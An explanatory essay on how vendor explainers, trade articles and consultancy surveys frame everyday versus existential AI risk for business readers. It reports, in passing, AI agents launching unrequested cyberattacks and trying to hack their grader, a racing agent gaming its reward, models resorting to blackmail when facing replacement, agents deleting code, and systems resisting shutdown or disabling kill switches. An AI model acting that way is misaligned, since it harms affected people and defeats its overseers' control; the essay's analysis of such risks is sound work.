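# Everyday and existential AI risk in business commentary: how companies are told about the dangers of AI

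## What business commentary on AI risk is, and the two kinds of risk it compares

Business commentary on AI risk is writing for managers, boards and investors about what could go wrong with artificial intelligence. Software vendors, consultancies, trade journalists and companies' own lawyers produce it. Their readers decide which AI systems a firm buys, how much it spends on controls and whether its shares are worth holding.

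Most of these writers focus on errors, security breaches, privacy and legal trouble. They usually postpone, dismiss or leave out the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Some critics say this hides the larger danger. Others think present harms deserve the attention they get, or suspect that talk of extinction is a way of selling AI.

### Who writes it, and what the law asks of them

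A *vendor explainer* is a web page or brochure from a company that sells AI software or cloud services, with a title such as "What are the risks of AI?". The typical reader is a manager who typed that question into a search engine, and the explainer is meant to move the manager closer to buying. Advertising law forbids vendors from deceiving customers about their products but leaves them largely free to choose which dangers of AI to discuss.

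Consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte write for directors and senior executives. A *consultancy report* is often based on a survey of other executives. The firm gives it away to show expertise and win advisory work. The report usually includes a disclaimer that its contents are not professional advice, so a reader who acts on it and loses money has little claim against the firm.

Journalists and outside contributors write *trade articles* for people in one industry or profession. The publisher earns money from subscriptions, events and advertising, and some of the advertisers may be vendors that the articles discuss. A company can sue for libel if an article makes false and damaging statements about it, but libel law doesn't cover a writer's failure to mention a danger.

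*Company filings* are different because investors can sue over a misleading omission as well as a false statement. US public companies must file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a prospectus on Form S-1. Both documents normally contain *risk factors*, passages that warn investors of things that could harm the company or its securities. A risk belongs there if it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company can be liable for a misleading prospectus even if nobody meant to deceive. The threat of a lawsuit encourages lawyers to include every danger they can think of, often as *boilerplate*, wording so general that it could appear unchanged in almost any company's report.

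### Mundane risk and existential risk

A *mundane risk* is a harm that present AI systems already cause, or could soon cause, to a firm or to the people it affects. In February 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a small sum to a passenger whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. "Mundane" refers to how familiar the harm is, not how severe, so the term also covers much graver harms, such as a wrongful arrest after a false match by face-recognition software.

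*Existential risk* here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Philosophers often define the second part more broadly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), for example, describes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The paper also retells the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people tell a *superintelligence*, a machine far more capable than they are, to make as many paper clips as possible. With enough power, the machine would have two reasons to get rid of people, even without malice: they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and their bodies contain atoms that could become paper clips. The thought experiment is meant to show that high intelligence does not guarantee a harmless goal.

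Writers usually separate the two kinds of risk by scope and severity. Everyday risks could harm some people or firms, while existential risks could harm everyone, including future generations. Existential risks are also harder to assess. Risk managers normally describe a risk by its likelihood and impact, and Kasirzadeh notes that data for such estimates are scarce or unreliable when the event has no precedent. Many firms keep a *risk register*, which lists each risk with its likelihood, impact, owner and controls. A manager can easily enter a chatbot that misquotes fares, but would find it much harder to decide what likelihood to give human extinction, or who in the firm should own that risk.

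Still, the two kinds of risk can be hard to separate, as AI agents show. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses an episode from that year known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the *frontier labs*, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. By his account, a swarm of agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

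This is a security breach for the owner of an attacked system, and it belongs in the risk register with the others. It is also an operational failure for the operator of the agents, with consequences for its legal position and its customers. It is a small case of lost control too, since the agents pursued something other than what people had asked of them. Amodei argues that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is one executive's judgment about an incident involving a competitor, though he adds that similar, milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

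Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from a Washington research institute, regards extinction as a remote concern. It gives examples of AI systems that did what their instructions literally allowed rather than what their developers wanted. One system, rewarded for points in a computer racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The commentary argues that such failures stay limited because the systems are narrow. It agrees with Amodei that whether a failure is a nuisance or a disaster depends on how much the system can do, but disagrees with him about how fast capabilities are growing.

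Kasirzadeh also blurs the line between everyday and existential risk. Most discussion of existential risk assumes a *decisive* event, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh adds an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many lesser disruptions gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions come from unaccountable systems, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic and environmental instability. Several of these would fit in any corporate risk register. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect. The hypothesis is a philosophical argument about possible causes, not a measurement, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold would lie. If it is right, though, a firm that reduces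 bias or misinformation also slightly reduces existential risk, even if no one there describes the work that way.

### "Existential" in the business sense

Managers also hear "existential" used in another sense. A speaker at an industry conference who calls AI an existential threat to publishers or law firms means that it could put them out of business. The advice that follows is generally some version of "adopt AI or die".

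The two meanings call for opposite responses. Moving faster makes sense for a company that fears its competitors will get ahead, but it makes matters worse if the danger is that people will lose control of AI. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, describes how the first fear can increase the second danger. A developer that chooses caution may fall behind its competitors, so each has a reason to cut corners even if all of them would prefer a slower race. The center quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "A race starts today" at the launch of the company's AI search engine in 2023. Anyone who searches business documents for the word "existential" will therefore find two nearly opposite messages and has to read the surrounding sentence to tell them apart. Below, "existential risk" always means the risk to humanity.

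### Framing, and what different evidence can establish

Two writers can agree on every fact about AI and still leave their readers with different ideas of what is wrong and what to do. Communication scholars call the mechanism *framing*. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as picking out certain sides of a subject and giving them *salience*, which makes readers more likely to notice them, find meaning in them and remember them. In a full frame, the writer defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgment and recommends a remedy, though many frames include only some of these.

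A vendor might write, "Careless staff who paste client data into unapproved chatbots are putting their companies at risk, so every firm needs a secure AI platform." Here the problem is a data leak, the victim is the company, and the cause is its staff. The word "careless" expresses a judgment of them, and the remedy is something the vendor sells. All of this could be true, but a privacy regulator could describe the same leak with the clients as victims, the employer at fault for providing no approved tool, and a fine as the remedy.

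What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the first program as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described it as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it, although the outcomes were the same.

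Entman warns that a frame researchers find in a document may not have influenced anyone, because how much a point stands out depends on the reader's existing beliefs as well as on the text. He also faults researchers who simply add up positive and negative statements, because this gives a headline and a stray clause the same weight.

Each kind of evidence about business commentary has different limits. Texts show what writers say and what they omit. A risk factor about uncontrollable AI proves that a company's lawyers thought it worth including, but not that the board ever discussed it. Surveys show what managers report about their worries and precautions, though people who answer for their employer have some reason to sound prudent. Experiments that give different texts to randomly chosen groups can show what readers take from a text, although volunteers may read more attentively than busy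 executives. Only records of practice, such as budgets, staffing, audits and incident logs, show what firms actually do.

### How the two risks came to be set against each other

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing wrote about it in 1950, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. The fear reached a wide public in 2014. That December, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted the physicist as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The article also mentioned the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat", and a nearer fear, that clever machines would quickly destroy millions of jobs. Nobody in the article suggested that one worry must displace the other. The best-known dismissal came in 2015, when, according to Brookings,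 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that worrying about existential risk was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The public quarrel began in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They blamed a race between AI labs and objected that "unelected tech leaders" were making the decisions. They called on labs to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to a pause.

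The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary of the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should pursue transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices. In Entman's terms, the two sides shared some remedies but disagreed about the problem and its cause, because the signatories saw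 the danger largely in what future machines might do, while Gebru and her colleagues saw it in what companies were already doing.

A much shorter text, only one sentence long, appeared on May 30, 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, but no leaders from Meta. The same release called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already suffer from AI. The statement itself, which was the part that spread, did not mention those harms.

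In June 2023, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk was itself harmful. In its view, the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also complained that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. An article in Scientific American said the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity. Some on the other side were dismissive too. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about existential risk, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

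Others rejected the choice between discussing present harms and discussing extinction. In July, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) answered the editorial and objected to critics who would push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future. A month later, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued for discussing present harms and catastrophic risks together. The *distraction claim* is that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms, and researchers have since tested it on readers.

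By July 2025, when Brookings published its commentary, the argument for addressing present harms first had come to rest partly on timing. Brookings accepted that the extreme risks might one day need a response, but thought there was plenty of time because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That premise is now out of date. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

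In September 2026, Amodei called for the labs to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly supported him, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition and the profit motive among the obstacles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt but proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws as of December 2. It also quoted David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, who calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and startups cannot.

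## What vendor explainers and trade articles say

Six explainers and articles for business readers, all published or revised since 2024, mention the possibility that AI could endanger humanity. Most say little about how that could happen, and their advice to companies is largely about other risks.

Two of the six come from IBM, which sells AI software and consulting. One is a list of ten dangers that the news distributor PublicNow (2024) carried in September of that year. The other, *What is AI safety?*, is an undated explainer. Thomas wrote *18 Risks and Dangers of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for Built In, a technology site with a job board. Its staff updated the list in January 2026. *AI existential risk*, a feature from the trade publisher TechTarget, cites research from 2026. Adriano Koshiyama, who wrote SiliconANGLE's *AI’s existential risks* (2025), is joint chief executive of Holistic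 AI, which sells a platform for governing AI. Marr (2026), who wrote *When Does AI Become Too Dangerous To Ignore?*, is a business author who also advises large companies.

This small, hand-picked sample leans towards writers who discuss existential risk, since two of the six pieces have it in their titles. It can show what kinds of wording exist but not how common each kind is, and it includes no readership figures. Wording is also poor evidence of motive, because a writer who calls a danger remote may be protecting sales or may believe it.

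| Text | Place of existential risk | Main advice to companies | What the reader can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PublicNow, IBM's ten dangers | Fifth of ten | "Get ready" for the technology | Explore IBM's governance software |
| IBM, on AI safety | Fourth of six, after loss of control | Seven measures, from bias testing to human oversight | Book a demonstration of the same software |
| Thomas | Fifteenth of 18 | Monitor algorithms, use good data, set internal standards | Look at job listings |
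| TechTarget | Subject of the article | A risk heat map, a pledge and seven questions | Read more articles on AI |
| SiliconANGLE | Subject of the article | Explainable models, governance, regulation, a "kill switch" | Read about the author's governance platform |
| Marr | Opening, before five nearer risks | Build a culture in which people use AI safely | Buy books, join a mailing list |

### IBM's ten dangers

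IBM begins its list by warning that AI can threaten "security, privacy and even human existence". The ten passages that follow cover bias, cyberattacks, data privacy, environmental damage, existential risk, intellectual property, job losses, lack of accountability, lack of explainability and misinformation. The order looks alphabetical, so existential risk's fifth place doesn't indicate its importance. In PublicNow's copy, existential risk gets about 150 words of running text, compared with roughly 100 each for bias and cyberattacks.

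The other passages are much more concrete, though. On bias, IBM explains how a system picks up prejudice from its training data and names people who are harmed: job applicants whom screening software marks down for their gender, patients from underserved groups who get less accurate diagnoses, and communities that policing software singles out. On cyberattacks, it describes cloned voices and phishing emails, and says that companies have secured only 24 percent of their generative AI projects and that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. On the environment, it cites an estimate that training one language model emits over 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, nearly five times what an average car emits in its lifetime. Its examples of lack of accountability are fatal crashes of self-driving cars and wrongful arrests, and its example of misinformation is robocalls that imitated President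 Joe Biden's voice to keep people from voting.

On existential risk, IBM reports other people's warnings: the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's remarks that spring and the one-sentence statement on extinction. It says these dangers are "often seen as less immediate" than others, without saying by whom, but that "they remain significant". It ends by defining superintelligence and *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, a theoretical machine with human-like intelligence, but never explains why either might harm anyone. A manager would learn that well-known scientists are worried but could not judge from this whether they are right.

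IBM's advice also differs from risk to risk. PublicNow's copy of the text omits the bulleted steps, but the difference shows in the sentences that introduce them. For cyberattacks, IBM offers ways for companies to "secure their AI pipeline". For job losses, it recommends retraining staff and using AI to help workers rather than replace them. For existential risk, it concedes that superintelligent AI "might seem like science fiction" and tells organizations that they "can get ready for these technologies". Getting ready for a technology does not make it safer, in the way that securing a system makes a breach less likely, and a company would do it anyway before adopting the technology.

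IBM ends by telling readers that reducing the risks of AI "can give enterprises a competitive edge" and recommending its own product, watsonx.governance. The software lets customers oversee AI models from any vendor, check their accuracy and monitor them for bias. It is therefore a plausible remedy for the first danger on the list and some of the others, but IBM doesn't claim that it would help against the fifth.

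This imbalance is defensible, because most of IBM's readers buy AI systems rather than build the most advanced ones, and a bank can do far more about a biased lending model than about a superintelligence. But customers can still restrict what an AI agent can do, ask a developer for the results of its safety tests, or support regulation. The list could have included these steps, since it offers practical ones for every other danger.

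### Loss of control as a danger of its own

IBM's *What is AI safety?* sorts AI risks into six types: bias, privacy, loss of control, existential risks, malicious misuse and cybersecurity. The passage on loss of control is only 56 words long, but it explains how this could happen. Advanced systems, "especially those built to operate as autonomous agents", can be unpredictable, and if they can make decisions independently, "they might be difficult to stop". IBM does not call this danger distant or hypothetical.

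Under existential risks, by contrast, IBM warns that very advanced systems might endanger humanity "if mismanaged", that an AI race could threaten geopolitical stability, and that people might use AI for cyberwarfare or to manipulate whole societies. The passage ends with the full text of the extinction statement. By separating loss of control from existential risk, IBM makes it look like something a company could plan for. But readers may not notice that many of the statement's signatories see loss of control as the main way extinction could come about.

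IBM then describes seven safety measures. Some bear directly on dangerous behavior, such as stress tests and *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Another measure is human oversight, in which operators watch a system, step in when necessary and make the final decision in critical situations. This depends on operators being able to step in, but IBM had warned a few paragraphs earlier that intervening might become impossible. Its account of oversight doesn't cover how a company would keep the ability to intervene as its systems grow more capable.

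Even so, IBM repeats in its explainer the Center for AI Safety's figure that only 3 percent of technical research focuses on making AI safer, and cites a poll in which 83 percent of respondents worried that AI might accidentally cause a catastrophe. It also recommends several nonprofits that work on existential risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and then invites the reader to book a demonstration of watsonx.governance.

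### Recurring moves

The simplest way to mention existential risk without discussing it much is to put it in a long list. Thomas opens with Hinton's fear that machines "could decide to take over", but a summary box near the top omits it from nine dangers that include market volatility. Thomas returns to it at number 15, in about 170 words, roughly half the space given to job losses. NordVPN's *AI safety* likewise puts existential risks in a set of bullet points with accidents and hacking. Numbered lists make their entries look comparable, and both IBM's and Built In's place intellectual property straight after existential risk.

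Thomas also gives the danger a misleading name, "Uncontrollable Self-Aware AI", and describes a machine that becomes conscious and perhaps malicious. The standard argument requires neither consciousness nor malice. The paper-clip machine in Bostrom's thought experiment has no feelings about people. The best evidence in Thomas's own passage does not involve consciousness either. Anthropic found in simulated stress tests that some leading models would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement, and Google has extended its safety rules to cover future models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down. A reader who finds conscious machines absurd may dismiss this evidence along with the passage's example of a Google engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient.

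Other writers treat the existential danger as less urgent than present risks. Marr takes Amodei's warnings seriously and reports his prediction that AI could be building its own successors within one or two years. Marr also writes that the people building AI "think they should stop, but can't" because their competitors won't. Ordinary people may picture a runaway superintelligence from *The Matrix* or *Terminator*, Marr writes, "but the most pressing risks are more grounded in the here and now". Marr lists cyberattacks, job losses, bad decisions by autonomous systems, damage to mental health, and the power that AI could give to whoever controls it.

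This is hard to reconcile with the forecast. One or two years is well within the period that large companies plan for, so Marr would need a reason to think Amodei is wrong before setting the larger danger aside, and offers none. Marr's two categories also overlap. The present risks include reports of agents that deleted a business's code or tried to blackmail people who threatened to shut them down. Those are small failures of human control, the same problem that worries Amodei on a larger scale.

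Tableau's *What are the risks of artificial intelligence (AI)?*, from a company that sells data-analysis software, makes a sharper distinction between "real-life" risks, such as privacy, legal issues and bias, and "purely hypothetical situations that may happen in the future". Consultants also separate the two. Arthur D. Little's *Be careful out there*, for example, turns from existential risk to "less severe but more likely risks". Those risks probably are less severe and more likely, but that doesn't settle which risks deserve attention, since the size of a risk depends on both severity and likelihood. Companies insure their buildings against fire, for example, even though a broken printer is far more likely.

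Some writers also dismiss the danger as science fiction. BuildAIQ's *AI Ethics & Risks 101*, from a small education site, tells readers that AI risk "is not one big scary robot problem" and directs them to "smaller, messier harms". Vadapalli's *Is AI Dangerous?*, on the site of the course provider upGrad, uses the word "rumors" for what readers may have heard about AI's effect on jobs, health and the future, and promises to settle the debate "once and for all" in an eight-minute read. IBM's *Getting ready for artificial general intelligence with examples* reassures readers that language models are "not the thinking machines promised by science fiction". Its examples, LaMDA and GPT-3, date from the early 2020s and are long out of date.

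Comparing AI risk to films is not an argument against it, because a film can be silly about a real danger. Brent Smolinski, an IBM vice president, does give an argument in IBM's *AI superintelligence*. He calls talk of superintelligence "totally exaggerated" and points out that machines learn far less efficiently than people do. This is a fair observation about how current systems learn, but it is weaker evidence of how capable they can become, since developers can compensate with more data and computing power. Koshiyama uses science fiction for the opposite purpose, beginning with HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that the concerns behind the story are now part of serious discussions about governing AI.

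TechTarget makes the distraction claim at greatest length. It calls people who fear catastrophe "doomsayers" and reports the view that their story "distracts from more likely AI dangers enterprises need to heed", such as bias, invented facts, privacy risks and security breaches. Abhishek Gupta, the late founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told the publication in 2023 that open letters calling for a pause used up attention without changing anything. Davi Ottenheimer, an executive at the data-sharing company Inrupt, saw "a cynical ploy" in OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT while calling it dangerous. Neither man measures how much attention was lost. The article still proceeds as if they were right, and asks how companies should think about risk "if AI doomerism isn't likely to prove useful".

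Three of the six experts who advise managers in the TechTarget article work for software vendors: Ottenheimer, Andrew Pery of Abbyy and Kimberly Nevala of SAS. Hinton is the only person quoted in support of the fear that machines will outgrow human control, and his words come from an old BBC interview. Nobody in the article answers the distraction claim on behalf of the people that claim criticizes.

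Some of the experts' advice is useful whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction. Ottenheimer suggests that customers ask vendors who talk about safety where the controls are enforced. Nevala's questions for a company include how a system could fail, how people might misuse it and what second-order effects it could have. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a center at Santa Clara University, argues that solving problems now is good practice for solving bigger ones later. On this view, work on present harms helps with existential risk rather than competing with it. How much it helps depends on the problem, since a team that learns to stop a faulty agent has learned something relevant to loss of control, and probably more than it would by correcting a biased data set.

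Green also redefines the term, telling TechTarget that the "realistic AI existential risks" are "more mundane": content that grabs people's attention and blinds them to important issues, or marketing software that lures them into buying things that harm them. Since both are already happening, Green concludes that the existential risk is "100% real". This sounds like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but leaves out the eventual collapse. Without such a path to catastrophe, calling manipulative advertising "existential" only makes the word less useful for describing extinction.

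Other texts treat the danger as a task for the governance department. Koshiyama wrote his article for SiliconANGLE after a customer asked for a presentation on existential risk, which he properly defines as "scenarios where AI threatens human survival or drastically alters civilization". He warns that once AI can rapidly improve itself, "traditional oversight mechanisms may become obsolete". He advises chief information officers today to invest in explainable models, evaluate their AI systems continually, argue for regulation that is not excessive, and establish a "kill switch" that halts an AI system before it escapes human control.

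Advising companies to have a reliable way to stop their current agents is sensible, but it is a much weaker answer to the danger Koshiyama has just described. A kill switch is itself an oversight mechanism, and a machine like Bostrom's would have reason to disable it. The second step, ongoing evaluation, is close to what Holistic AI sells. Koshiyama adds in SiliconANGLE that governance can help companies "speed AI deployments". IBM makes the point more plainly in an e-book: "With governance as your safety net, there’s no reason to hold back". This makes governance a reason to deploy more AI, which helps if governance catches the relevant dangers but makes things worse if it catches only the familiar ones.

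TechTarget's heat map has a related weakness. The article advises companies to score each risk by its probability and severity, as they do in cybersecurity, and to separate known risks from areas of uncertainty. This is sound advice, but the article doesn't explain what to do with a risk of extreme severity and unknown probability, such as human extinction.

Finally, some writers discuss risk without mentioning danger to humanity. In a passage on why companies hesitate to trust AI, Coursera's *Is AI Dangerous?* names opaque recommendations, cybersecurity and bias, which "could leave a company vulnerable to litigation, compliance issues, and privacy concerns". The passage presents the company as the victim, rather than the person whom the biased system treated unfairly. IBM's *What is AI risk management?* gives privacy, security, ethics and law as examples of risks that companies fail to tackle.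 TechTarget's *15 AI risks businesses must confront and how to address them* is for organizations that want to use AI "with as little liability as possible", and starts with poor strategy, missing skills and lack of support from staff. None of this is false, and an article about managing a software project has no duty to discuss extinction. But a manager who relied on such passages would have no reason to think that AI risk includes extinction.

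### Writers who put the larger danger first

IBM's *What is superalignment?* is one of a few texts that fit none of these patterns. Superalignment means keeping AI systems that are smarter than people in line with human intentions. The article lists loss of control first among the risks of advanced AI, ahead of bias. It also says that current methods, which rely on human judgment, are "likely inadequate" for systems smarter than people, because people cannot reliably grade the work of a machine that understands more than they do. This warning is stronger than any in IBM's ten dangers.

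In an article, the security adviser behind PostQuantum reverses the usual order, starting from the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and offering a similar one before adding that a focus on existential risk is no excuse for ignoring other harms. In September 2025 Laney, a fellow of the analyst firm BARC, told executives that superintelligence was no longer only science fiction and that they certainly needed to prepare for it, even if the timing was uncertain. Laney leaves out the usual reassurance, but "prepare" can mean getting an organization ready to use superintelligence, as in IBM's list, rather than making sure it is safe.

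A large vendor can also hold several positions at once. Depending on which IBM page a search engine returns, a manager may read that superintelligence is wildly overhyped, that nobody yet knows how to control it, or that AI risk is a matter of privacy, security, ethics and law.

### From the "overlord" to the agent

IBM's public statements used to be more uniformly dismissive. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson business, wrote to the US Congress about AI on June 27, 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*. Watson was the system that had beaten champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*, a hostile article, quotes the letter at length. In it, Kenny rejected the "dystopian views" of "fearful prophets" who foresaw mass unemployment or an AI "overlord".

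Kenny argued that people who build AI and apply it in business can see that the technology gives no support to such fears. Kenny also wrote that people are harmed every day by what they don't know, such as what is wrong with a patient, so the real disaster would be to inhibit the technology before it reached its potential. The second argument still carries weight, because delay does cause some harm. The first could only apply to the systems of the time, and Kenny's critics were worried about later, more capable machines, on which experience with Watson had little bearing.

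Gizmodo asked several people to respond. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the critics to nuclear engineers who think about meltdowns and study ways to prevent them. He said it was the accident at Chernobyl that wrecked the nuclear industry's reputation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge research center on existential risk, addressed Kenny's assurance that critical decisions would always need human judgment. Tallinn said that would be true "if things go well", but only after hard work to make sure that increasingly autonomous systems "would stop and return control to humans". Francesca Rossi, then a computer science professor in Padua, agreed with Kenny and complained that some people were "needlessly raising fears that are unfounded".

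Two years later, IBM used the idea of an AI takeover as a joke in its marketing. In *3 things to do in Q3 to get ready for AI*, Goodman (2019) wrote that the films were right and AI was about to take over the world, or at least "the business world". Goodman added that companies that adopted AI would have an edge over those that did not.

By October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, IBM's position had shifted. In *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI*, a Sunday Times article that IBM also hosts on its newsroom site, Armitage (2023) interviewed the chief executive, Arvind Krishna. Krishna thought people were right to worry about attacks on infrastructure and about terrorists using AI, including for biological attacks. He dismissed the idea that AI systems could conspire to attack humans (Armitage's paraphrase) as "far-fetched". So Krishna accepted that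 AI could contribute to very severe harm, but only with a person behind it. Yet a system that pursues the wrong goal can do damage without conspiring with other systems or intending to hurt anyone. Eight weeks after the interview, IBM (2023) warned in an explainer that a superintelligence could pursue goals "existentially detrimental to humanity".

The larger change has been in what IBM sells. In 2017, Kenny presented Watson as a tool that would advise a doctor or a banker, who would then decide. Agents can act without supervision, and in IBM's *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?* IBM researcher Kush Varshney warns that this raises many further questions of trust. In March 2025 the company's AI ethics board published a paper on the opportunities and risks of agents and ways to mitigate the risks. The English edition, IBM's *AI agents* (2025), acknowledges that more powerful agents raise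 questions about their effect on society. The Portuguese edition, IBM's *Agentes de IA* (2025), lists Rossi as a co-chair of the board and an executive sponsor of the project.

IBM once told Congress not to fear loss of control, but it now warns customers about it. The new warnings are narrower, mostly concerning an agent that misbehaves inside one company, whereas Kenny was mocking the idea of a machine that rules humanity. Yet the technical question is the one Tallinn raised: how to get an autonomous system to stop and hand back control. The unrequested cyberattacks in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident showed that this question is more practical now than it was in 2017.

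The warnings also make customers responsible for more of the danger. asapdba's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026), a February article that draws on IBM researchers, discusses an international scientific report chaired by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The article tells companies that the most pressing risks may come from the complex systems they build around AI models rather than from the models themselves. If so, better governance by customers would help a great deal. It would help much less if the model were pursuing the wrong goal, because the customer did not train it and usually cannot inspect how it works.

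IBM now earns money from both AI agents and the software that oversees them. *IBM CEO Krishna* (Millward, 2026) says the company reported in April 2026 that its business in AI platforms, agents, assistants and the tools that coordinate them had passed $1.5 billion. That October, *AI is no longer just supporting the business* (Moore, 2026) presented an IBM vice president's advice on balancing excitement with realism, under a headline that called governance more important than ever. Less than three weeks later, in *IBM CEO*, Krishna (2026) told readers of Fortune that rationing AI "is a slow way to lose". He was writing about the cost of running AI, not about safety, but a manager who takes both pieces of advice will run more agents and need more software to oversee them.

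## What consultancies ask executives, and what they leave out

The surveys behind consultancy reports tend to ask about risk by having executives tick answers on a list the consultancy wrote.

People rarely go beyond such a list, even when they can. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. It read five issues to some of them and let the others answer in their own words. With the list, 58 percent chose the economy, and only 8 percent named something that wasn't on it. Without the list, 35 percent named the economy, and 43 percent named something that wasn't on it. Many people probably take a list as a guide to the kind of answer the questioner wants. In Entman's terms, a list makes some problems salient and hides others, so a survey can frame AI risk for respondents before they answer.

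Answers chosen from a list are easier to compare by the thousand than free-text answers, and keeping the options identical lets a consultancy track changes from year to year. But a low or missing figure for a danger may only mean that the consultancy didn't ask about it.

### McKinsey's 15 risks

McKinsey has surveyed companies about AI for nearly a decade. The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), draws on answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected between May 4 and June 8 and weighted by each country's share of the world economy. Among respondents who use AI in their own jobs, nearly three-quarters were top executives or senior managers.

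The report's main findings are about adoption and money. Nearly nine in ten respondents say their organization regularly uses AI in at least one part of the business. Among organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Only 37 percent of respondents credit AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The 30-page report covers risk in a short paragraph and a chart, within a passage about what the most successful companies do.

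The chart shows which AI-related risks the respondents' organizations are "working to mitigate". Respondents could choose from 15 risks, which are grouped here by subject beside the five that Deloitte offered in a survey discussed below.

| Subject | McKinsey's options, 2026 | Deloitte's options, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the system | Inaccuracy; explainability | Model quality, consistency and explainability |
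| Security and privacy | AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities; AI-driven social engineering; personal privacy | Data privacy and security |
| Law | Regulatory compliance; intellectual property infringement | Legal, intellectual property or regulatory compliance |
| Control of the system | Unauthorized or unintended action | Governance capabilities and oversight |
| The company's standing | Organizational reputation | None |
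| Workers and the public | Equity and fairness; workforce displacement; physical safety; environmental impact | Workforce impact |
| Whole countries | National security; political stability | None |
| Humanity as a whole | None | None |

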